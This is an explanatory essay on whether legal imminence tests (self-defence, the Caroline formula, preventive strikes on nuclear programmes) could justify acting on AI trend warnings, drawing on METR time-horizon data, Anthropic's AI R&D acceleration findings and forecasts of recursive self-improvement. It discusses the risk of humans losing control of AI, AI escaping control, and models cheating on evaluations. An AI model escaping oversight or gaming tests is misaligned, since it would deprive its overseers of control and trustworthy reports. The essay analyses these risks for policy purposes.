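# Legal imminence tests and warnings drawn from AI trends

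## What imminence means in law and why the law asks for it

Many legal systems make imminence a condition for acting before harm occurs. A person may strike an attacker first, a state may in some circumstances use force against an invasion that has not yet begun, and a regulator may pull a product off the market without the usual hearing, but generally only if the harm they fear is imminent. In ordinary speech the word means "about to happen". Courts and lawyers in different fields give it different meanings, and which one applies can affect whether acting early is lawful.

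Imminence has become important in the debate about artificial intelligence because the strongest warnings concern harm that has not happened. Suppose a legislature has given an official the power to halt any activity that presents an imminent danger to the public. Her staff show her a chart of how AI systems have performed over several years on some demanding kind of work. The line climbs steeply and is getting steeper. The researchers who drew it fear that the trend will lead to systems nobody can control, but they cannot point to a victim or give her a date for the harm. She has to decide whether the statute lets her act.

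A trend-based warning rests on the direction and speed of measured change, and the harm it concerns has not occurred and has no date. Most of the law on imminence grew out of disputes about fists, rifles and armies, in which someone could at least name the attacker.

### Near, nearly certain, or the last chance to act

People call a harm imminent because it is close in time, because it is nearly certain, or because this is the last moment at which anyone can prevent it. Usually all three are true at once, so people seldom separate them. When a man swings a hammer at someone's head, the blow is a fraction of a second away, it will almost surely land, and the victim has only that moment to duck.

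A harm can be close in time without being likely. Suppose a concrete dam above a town has a growing crack, which engineers measure every month. In one version of this example, a storm will reach the valley on Thursday, and the engineers put the chance that the dam fails that night at one in fifty. The flood would come soon, but by the engineers' estimate it probably won't happen.

In another version, no storm is coming. The crack grows by ten centimetres a year, nobody knows how to stop it, and the wall will fail once the crack has grown another three metres. Collapse is virtually certain, but it is thirty years away. The town council could spend a decade on other business and still have time to move everyone out.

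Now suppose the engineers think there is an even chance that the crack will reach the foundations. If it does, the wall will fail in about three years. The only remedy is a diversion tunnel that takes nearly three years to dig, and the contractor can start only in the dry season, which ends this month. If the council does not sign this month, it will lose its only chance to prevent a collapse that is years away and may never happen.

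Each of these readings has supporters in the law of armed force. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, found no authoritative definition of imminence. The legal scholar Noam Lubell requires an impending attack that is reasonably certain to occur in the foreseeable future. Marko Milanovic treats imminence as a matter of likelihood. Under the Tallinn Manual, a handbook on the law of cyber warfare, the test is whether a state that fails to act now could still defend itself once the attack starts. Britain, the United States and Australia have each adopted a list of factors drawn up by the lawyer Daniel Bethlehem: the immediacy of the threat, its probability, the likely damage, any continuing pattern of attacks and the prospect of other opportunities to act. O'Meara reports critics' complaint that nobody knows how much weight each factor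 carries.

The way "imminent" is read can decide whether a soldier may fire. *Just Strike* (Huntsman, 2018), a thesis by a United States Air Force major, describes a soldier in Afghanistan who sees a man digging beside a road that coalition convoys use. She believes that he is planting a bomb, but no convoy is approaching. She could fire under American rules of engagement, where "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate", but not under British, French or German rules, which equate the two. Huntsman also objects to the American wording because it tells soldiers to weigh all the facts and circumstances, which gives them little guidance. He would call a threat imminent when the commander can no longer put off choosing whether to strike or to prepare for the attack, provided that the enemy has both the will and the means to attack. If the enemy is still working to acquire the means, Huntsman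 counts the threat as emerging and rules out a first strike. So even an official who reads "imminent" as "last chance" may have to show that the danger already exists in some form.

### Why the law asks for imminence

One reason the law requires imminence is that a forecast of what someone will do next month is less reliable than an observation of what he is doing now, and events may change in the meantime. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (Allhoff, 2019) ultimately opposes the requirement, but first makes the case for it from American criminal trials. In *Ha v. State* (1995), a fishing-boat worker in Alaska had been beaten by a crewmate, who then came after him with a hammer and allegedly threatened to kill him. The next morning the worker went looking for the crewmate and shot him in the back. The appeals court accepted that the worker may have reasonably feared that the crewmate would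 kill him some day, but refused his claim of self-defence because inevitable harm is not the same as imminent harm.

The imminence requirement also guards against people who lie about a threat. Anyone who wants to hurt a rival can claim a future danger, but a danger that third parties can see unfolding is much harder to fake. In *State v. Schroeder* (1978), where a prisoner stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had threatened to rape him, the Nebraska Supreme Court saw "a very real danger in a rule which would legalize preventive assaults". O'Meara makes the same point about governments. Preventive force, used against a threat that may develop later when no attack is imminent, rests on conjecture, and militarily powerful states could use it to project force abroad while claiming to obey the law. Britain and the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half of the world's states, have both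 rejected preventive force.

The imminence requirement also keeps decisions with the institutions that normally make them. In *State v. Norman* (1989), a woman shot her sleeping husband, who had tortured her for years. The North Carolina Supreme Court denied her a self-defence instruction because she had "ample time and opportunity to resort to other means". That was a harsh reading of her situation, since she had been too afraid of him to file a complaint with the police. But the principle carries over to public law, where the other means are a legislature debating a bill or a regulator publishing a draft rule and hearing objections. If there is time for those, an official who uses emergency powers is taking a decision that belongs to those institutions.

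The imminence requirement also protects people from being harmed because of what others predict they will do. The legal theorist Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, whose argument Allhoff discusses, borrows an example from Larry Alexander. A man is having an affair with the wife of a jealous friend who always carries a gun, and he is sure that the friend will shoot him on finding out. Ferzan thinks the man may not shoot first, because the friend has done nothing and does not yet even intend to do anything. A company that has broken no rule could make a similar complaint if an official shut it down because of a forecast.

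### The complaint that it comes too late

Allhoff answers with a hypothetical about two astronauts who hate each other. One is about to cut the other's tether during a spacewalk. The victim's suit holds two days of life support, so his death is not imminent. But it is certain, and the only way to avoid it is to shoot now. Allhoff thinks it would be absurd to forbid the shot. In his view, imminence is only a proxy for necessity, because the further off a threat is, the more likely it is that a gentler remedy exists. When none exists, the law should not require imminence. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, had already moved partway in this direction by allowing force that is "immediately necessary". Its commentary gives the example of stopping an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements. Most states nevertheless kept the imminence requirement.

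The objection that an imminence test makes defenders wait too long is strongest when harm is fast or irreversible. If an attack takes minutes and the defence takes weeks to organise, a defender who waits to see the attack will be too late to stop it, and a court cannot compensate people who have been killed. The political theorist Michael Walzer made this objection to the formula from the Caroline affair of 1837, which he thought permitted little more than a reflex.

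The philosopher Steinhoff defends the requirement in *Self-Defense and Imminence*. He argues that only an imminent threat triggers the harsh standard of necessity that self-defence allows, and that force against more distant threats needs a different justification. Even Allhoff concedes that real cases of necessity without imminence do not exist, which is why he has to invent them. He also says that the best argument for the requirement is a practical one, as a stopgap against people who are too quick to plead necessity.

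This concession matters for the official with the chart. The astronaut in his example knows that he will die unless he shoots. Even if her statute required necessity instead of imminence, she would still have to show that the harm will come unless she acts and that no milder measure would prevent it, and a rising curve is not enough to show either. O'Meara, who is fairly sympathetic to states that cannot wait to be attacked, does not extend that sympathy to latent threats either, however grave.

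### What a finding of imminence permits

The harm from a mistaken finding of imminence depends on the power that the finding grants. A state that wrongly bombs its neighbour kills people and may start a war. A government that wrongly suppresses speech never hears the arguments it silenced. American law therefore lets the government punish advocacy of lawbreaking only where the speaker aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to bring it about. A regulator who wrongly suspends a pesticide costs its maker some sales, perhaps a season's worth, and can lift the suspension later. It would be reasonable to demand much stronger proof for the bombing than for the suspension.

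Where a government has a duty to protect people from serious and immediate risks, a strict reading of the test instead frees the government from having to act and leaves the people at risk without help. The state of necessity is a separate matter. It is a defence in international law that excuses a breach of duty needed to avert a grave and imminent peril. O'Meara notes that Lubell has warned against applying rulings on that defence to the law of armed force.

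Domestic criminal law has its own necessity defence, and in 2026 an activist tried to use it based on a warning about AI. Wynd Kaufmyn belongs to Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025 she and other members chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, her lawyer planned to argue that she had broken the law to prevent a more serious harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. The jury convicted her on four misdemeanour counts, as CBS News reported in *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. The judge later dismissed one count and sentenced her to fourteen days in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail,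 hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The case is weak evidence of how courts will treat such warnings, because jurors give no reasons and their verdict binds no other court. They could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still doubted that chaining one door would help.

### Trends and lead time

A government has better tools than a forced shutdown, but they take time. Lead time is how long the ordinary legal process needs to produce a protective measure, including gathering evidence, holding hearings, passing a rule and getting through the first round of litigation. It determines the latest date the process can start and still finish before the harm occurs. If the harm is three years away and the lead time is two, the process has to begin within a year.

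When a trend speeds up, the same calculation can require action while the danger still looks small. Suppose the crack in the dam now doubles in length every six months and the wall fails when the crack reaches sixteen metres. If the town needs eighteen months to obtain an order to drain the reservoir, the crack will double three times in that period, so the town must start when the crack is two metres long. In general, the process has to begin when the crack reaches the failure length divided by 2^(L/d), where L is the lead time and d the doubling time. If the doubling time is three months, the crack doubles six times during the same proceedings, and the town must start at twenty-five centimetres, when most people looking at the wall would see nothing to worry about.

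The engineers can do this calculation because they know the length at which the wall fails. People who warn about AI have a curve and a rough doubling time, but no agreed point on the curve at which the harm begins. Without that point, nobody can work out when the last chance to act will pass, or whether it already has.

The legal record bears on whether a trend can ever count as imminent, under any reading that courts and regulators have adopted, and on whether the law should set thresholds on the trend itself. For example, the town could pass an ordinance that the reservoir must come down once the crack reaches two metres. An inspector could then measure the crack and apply the ordinance without asking whether a collapse was imminent. The hard part would be settling beforehand, in the council, who picks the number and on what evidence.

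## What the measurements of AI progress showed by late 2026

A chart of AI progress that reached an official in late 2026 would probably have come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. A model with a two-hour horizon has about even odds of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

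### How METR measures the time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that have clear success criteria, so that a computer can score the answers. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it averages the times of their successful attempts to get the task's length. An AI model then tries each task six times, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

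One way to write the curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the time a human needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and k controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). With k = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

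A model that succeeds half the time overall can perform very unevenly across tasks. METR examined the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, on tasks that take a human between ninety minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated fourteen models on a larger set of 228 tasks. Its figures for five of them are below. The value for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came later. In June, Anthropic reported METR's finding that the model could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours.

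| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | none |

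In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are approximate.

A model with a sixteen-hour horizon cannot necessarily do two days of a professional's job. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do with no knowledge of the company, and most real jobs are messier and involve other people. The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

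### How fast the horizon doubles

The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting year. In METR's January table, it was 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but says it probably measures a slightly different mix of difficulty. A later fit, which Dror Poleg reproduces on his website, covers models up to April 2026 and gives a doubling time of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

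These differences affect how much time officials have to prepare. Suppose an official's experts fear a model that can complete a month of human work, about 160 hours, on its own. That is ten times the sixteen hours of Claude Mythos Preview, or 3.3 doublings. Models would reach that point in about ten months at 89 days per doubling, fourteen months at 131 days, and twenty-one months at 196 days. If the official needs eighteen months to get a protective measure through the ordinary process, she has enough time only at the slowest rate. The one-month threshold is hypothetical, since METR's chart does not mark a danger point.

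### Why METR does not trust values above sixteen hours

METR measures a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, so it needs tasks long enough that the model fails many of them. In January it had only 31 tasks that it expected to take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its horizon lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the measurement by many hours. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a notice that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

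Errors in the human times may also inflate the measured horizons. METR (2026) found in March that correcting for these errors could lower the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

METR expects the error mainly in the most capable models, those near the edge of the task set. If the error were the same for every model, it would matter little, since an overstatement of 30% puts the curve about half a doubling ahead, or roughly two months at 129 days per doubling. This is why *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on Substack, tells policymakers to pay more attention to the slope than to the latest value. But an error that grows with capability also makes the slope look steeper than it is.

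### How much of Anthropic's research AI does

The time horizon measures what models can do in a test. Many of the people who are most worried care more narrowly about how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. If AI systems could do all the research themselves, each generation producing a more capable one with little or no human input, the result would be recursive self-improvement (RSI).

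In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* also reports that AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and that Anthropic found no work at AL5.

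Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models for the rating. It acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method that other companies could follow, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be explained by small rating errors, but it could still be partly an artefact if, for instance, employees changed how they recorded their work.

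The index also measures who does the research, not how fast it goes. If the AI-led 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, while the rest went on at its old pace, research would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. In practice the rest sped up too, because AI helped with most of it. But people may hold up the work that AI has made faster. In June, Anthropic said that human code review had become its new bottleneck, The Decoder reported.

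### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace

Anthropic has separately estimated the speed-up, and under its safety policy a twofold acceleration due to AI would cross one of its thresholds. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company was less sure in the private version of the report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

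The company's published estimate of the speed-up from Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In September the company still did not claim a twofold speed-up.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed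 up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

METR looked for causes of the faster pace other than AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not explain the change. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted so long. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Human researchers remained in control of the process.

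A court would have trouble checking much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

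People outside Anthropic could also see fewer models than people inside it, because the trend includes three models that the company had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who could see only the public models could reasonably have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold is still in dispute. Its policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thinks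 the company has crossed it. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) also quotes Anthropic's filing for a public share sale, which said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Legal tests use the same word, but the filing applies it to a rate of progress, so a lawyer who quoted the phrase as an admission that harm was imminent would be misreading it.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

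Even if Anthropic is now moving twice as fast, it may not keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or computers. A weaker feedback loop can still make progress faster, but it needs growing inputs to keep going. The doubled pace METR describes could come from this weaker kind of loop.

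The September paper multiplies three quantities: the return to research effort, the extra research effort that each gain in AI capability provides, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than one. The economists put the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. They put the extra capability from more efficient algorithms at 6.5, based on how the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's summary of many benchmarks, rises with computing power. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

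Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on x, the productivity gain per point, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Compounded evenly over sixteen points, that is about 9% per point. This is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

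However, the average may hide a recent rise. If the last four points alone had doubled productivity, each would have added about 19%, enough to pass the threshold. The paper does not claim that this happened, but it says that the effect of each point is probably increasing and that a self-sustaining acceleration is still possible in the near future. It also gives reasons to doubt that such an acceleration will occur. Experiments need computing power that companies may not be able to buy fast enough, and easy algorithmic improvements may run out. Better training data may matter more than clever algorithms. AI could also get much better at narrow, checkable work such as programming without improving as much at everything else.

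Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from late September, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He admits he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith summarises Naam's argument that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that returns to research diminish, that further progress needs exponentially more money and computing power, and that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating.

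METR's November report weakens the last of these arguments, at least for Anthropic's unreleased models. The argument about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. METR saw no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but according to Mowshowitz, the company redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

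### Warnings and forecasts

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, was arriving and that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that the post followed an Anthropic employee's claim to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had checked the proof at the time.

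Wang runs AI development at a company that competes to build these systems. It is harder to dismiss him as a salesman because he has inside knowledge and was warning against his own industry's course. But TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported that he also defended Meta's safety record. He did not propose that Meta slow down, and Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, criticised him for that. The account in Common Dreams also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who had said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who thinks there is no risk that superintelligence is coming.

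Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra notes that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's June scenarios include one in which the trend stalls, though the company thinks that unlikely.

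Even if most of these forecasters agreed, that would not settle when the danger begins. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that superintelligence has no universally agreed technical threshold. It also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control. Experts disagree about how likely such an escape is.

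### The 2026 record

An official defending an early intervention at the end of 2026 could rely on six findings, referred to here as the 2026 record. None of them shows when any harm would occur, and researchers have not agreed on the level of capability at which the danger begins. Much of the data comes from the company whose work it describes. Hacking incidents involving AI agents are separate evidence about past events.

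1. The 50% time horizon of leading models rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least sixteen hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This is METR's measurement of how well they do self-contained software tasks. It leaves open what they can do in ordinary jobs, and the latest value lies at the limit of what METR can measure.

2. The horizon doubled every 89 to 196 days in METR's January table, depending on the starting year, and about every four months since 2023 in a later fit. Growth has been fast and has probably sped up. A doubling time alone does not show how long is left.

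3. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. People are handing over a growing share of the work, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own models, and the company found no fully autonomous research.

4. Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR's best guess in November was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, the finding covers one company, and most of the key evidence is secret.

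5. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point of AI capability adds about 9% to research productivity, when a self-sustaining acceleration needs about 15%. By this estimate the feedback loop was too weak in September but getting stronger. Both numbers depend on rough assumptions, and Naam thinks the gap is far wider.

6. Senior people in the industry, Wang among them, warn that humans could lose control of AI, and some forecasters expect superintelligence by 2030 or sooner. Their warnings are evidence of what informed people fear. Other informed people disagree, and a forecast does not establish that the harm will occur.

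## The Caroline and attacks on programmes that are not yet dangerous

International lawyers trace the argument about striking first to the Caroline, an American steamboat. In 1837 rebels in Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, failed to overthrow the British colonial government. That December a group of armed men, many of them American, occupied Navy Island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River and attacked the mainland from there. The United States government tried to stop its citizens from helping, with little success. On 29 December the Caroline carried men and supplies to the island from Fort Schlosser, on the New York shore.

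Colonel Allan MacNab, the local British commander, watched these trips and decided to destroy the boat. According to Kearley's *Raising the Caroline*, he meant to do it in Canadian waters, but by nightfall the Caroline had returned to Fort Schlosser. His men crossed the river anyway. The crew and twenty-three Americans who had found no lodging in town were on board. The raiders set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. Kearley counts two dead, though other accounts name only one, Amos Durfee.

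Washington protested, and Henry Fox, the British minister there, replied that the Caroline was a pirate vessel and the raid an act of self-defence. The Americans formally demanded redress in May 1838, according to *The case of Alexander McLeod*, but without success. In 1840 New York arrested McLeod, a British subject, and charged him with murder and arson for his supposed part in the raid. A jury eventually acquitted him. Britain's protest against the trial gave the new Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, a reason to reopen the older dispute. He told Fox on 24 April 1841 what Britain would have to prove, and repeated the passage in a letter to the British envoy Lord Ashburton on 27 July 1842.

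### Webster's formula

Webster wrote that Britain must show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that its forces must have done "nothing unreasonable or excessive" on American soil.

The Caroline formula does not contain the word "imminent". "Instant" describes the need to act, and that need can be instant while the harm is still some way off, as with the dam whose only remedy has to start this month. Most lawyers nevertheless read "instant" and "no moment for deliberation" as meaning that the attack must be very close. "Overwhelming" describes how strongly the danger presses on the government, and "no choice of means" rules out force where something milder would work. *The Law of the Day*, a chapter on the affair, treats these last two phrases as parts of necessity. The ban on excessive force, which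 lawyers now call proportionality, limits what the defender may do after deciding to act.

MacNab's raid fits Webster's formula badly. He could have waited for the Caroline's next trip into Canadian waters, and he had time to organise a night crossing. *The Merits of the Case* quotes a historian who concluded that the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements. The English jurist Robert Phillimore, who defended the raid in 1842, pointed out that the rebels on the island were firing on the British frontier day and night. If he was right, the most famous precedent for anticipatory self-defence concerned an attack that had already begun.

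Kearley thinks modern lawyers have misused Webster's formula. Webster was complaining that one country had used force inside another that was at peace with it. In his day a state needed no legal reason to go to war, so a general rule of self-defence would have served little purpose. Writers began applying his formula to self-defence in general only after the UN Charter restricted the use of force. Kearley points out that this leads to strange results. A country might have no right to fight back against an invasion of a remote, uninhabited border region, because the danger to the nation would be neither instant nor overwhelming.

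### Whether any right exists before an attack

The Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some eminent lawyers, including Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup, took this to mean that states have no right of self-defence until an attack occurs. Henkin argued that an actual attack is hard to fabricate or misread. Others feared that if every state could strike first, each would try to do so before the other did. Even Brownlie conceded that a state might intercept a hostile fleet on the high seas if the fleet's government had announced that it was going to attack.

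By 2015 this was a minority view, according to Deeks's *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015). Its opponents argue that an "inherent" right must be the one states had before the Charter, including the right in Webster's formula, which the war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo had cited. In 2004 a panel reporting to the UN Secretary-General agreed that a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The International Court of Justice declined to rule on the point in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Webster's formula therefore has wide support as customary law, but its place in the Charter is unsettled.

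Deeks reserves the term "anticipatory self-defence" for force against an attack that is about to happen, such as a missile launch. She uses "pre-emptive" for force used when the defender sees a specific course of action that will shortly turn into an attack, and "preventive" for force against an attack that may come at an unknown time and place. Governments and scholars use these words loosely, and much of the argument about weapons programmes is over which term applies to a bomb that is still being built.

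### Osirak, North Korea and Syria

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The Security Council condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a violation of the Charter. Deeks attributes the reaction partly to other governments not believing that Iraq's programme had become a tangible threat to use force, let alone a threat of imminent attack. Iraq was building in the open and letting international inspectors visit, and the reactor could have served peaceful purposes.

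Mallone and Seibert, in *Anticipatory Self-Defense*, also classify Osirak as preventive. The two United States Air Force lawyers place a nuclear programme on a continuum that starts with a state training scientists, building power plants and buying raw materials, and ends with it launching missiles and its enemies detecting signs of a planned attack. Because the early stages usually last a long time, Mallone and Seibert think that an infant programme poses no genuine threat and that attacking it is generally illegal.

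Mallone and Seibert's main case, North Korea, shows the danger of waiting. The country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, admitted to having nuclear weapons in 2005 and tested one underground in 2006. In November 2017 it launched an intercontinental missile. An attack in the early years would have been preventive, and one after 2006 would have risked a nuclear reply. Mallone and Seibert ask whether the United States would accept the loss of Los Angeles or Chicago to consult the Security Council first.

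Israel attacked another reactor in September 2007, near al Kibar in Syria, and this time hardly any government objected. Deeks writes that this reactor did not satisfy Webster's formula either, because Syria was some way from producing fissile material and further from a weapon. But Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help, and the CIA later released a video and a detailed briefing to show that the reactor was designed to make plutonium for weapons. Deeks suggests that states may have become more tolerant of early force against nuclear programmes, though she says a single case cannot prove it. Governments may also have stayed quiet more because Syria was unpopular than because of any view about the law.

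### The 2002 doctrine and the strikes on Iran

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States claimed a wider right to use force. Its 2002 National Security Strategy said that it might do so "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The United States argued that enemies with weapons of mass destruction could strike with little or no warning and that their victims could do little afterwards. The strategy called this pre-emption, but several scholars thought it described preventive force.

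When the United States invaded Iraq the next year, it based its legal case on earlier Security Council resolutions rather than on this doctrine, as Deeks notes. She also finds that states have seldom used anticipatory or pre-emptive self-defence as their legal justification, perhaps because they expect doing so to harm them politically.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. American officials justified the February strikes as protecting American forces and Israel, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026). The United States also sent the Security Council a letter under Article 51. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argued in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the letter failed to identify a legal basis for the attack.

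Iran has since also claimed self-defence. Fighting resumed after a truce in April, and *Iran says defensive strikes on Israeli targets were legitimate self-defense* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that on 7 June Iran's foreign ministry defended the strikes as legitimate under the Charter. *Iran Cites UN Self-Defence for Retaliatory Strikes on US* (2026) reports that three days later Iran invoked Article 51 for attacks on American bases, which followed American strikes on southern Iran. Iran was relying on attacks that had already happened, so it did not need to argue that an attack was imminent.

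In November the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued in *Why US attacks on Iran violate international law* that treating a potential threat as grounds for force would mean accepting preventive war on the judgement of a single state. He is a party to the dispute, and The Tribune's *Araghchi asserts Iranian right to self-defense* reports his article as one government's case. But he also cites an American lawyer. He writes that on 6 March the president of the American Branch of the International Law Association called the attack unlawful because speculation about the future cannot justify force.

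### How far the requirement stretches

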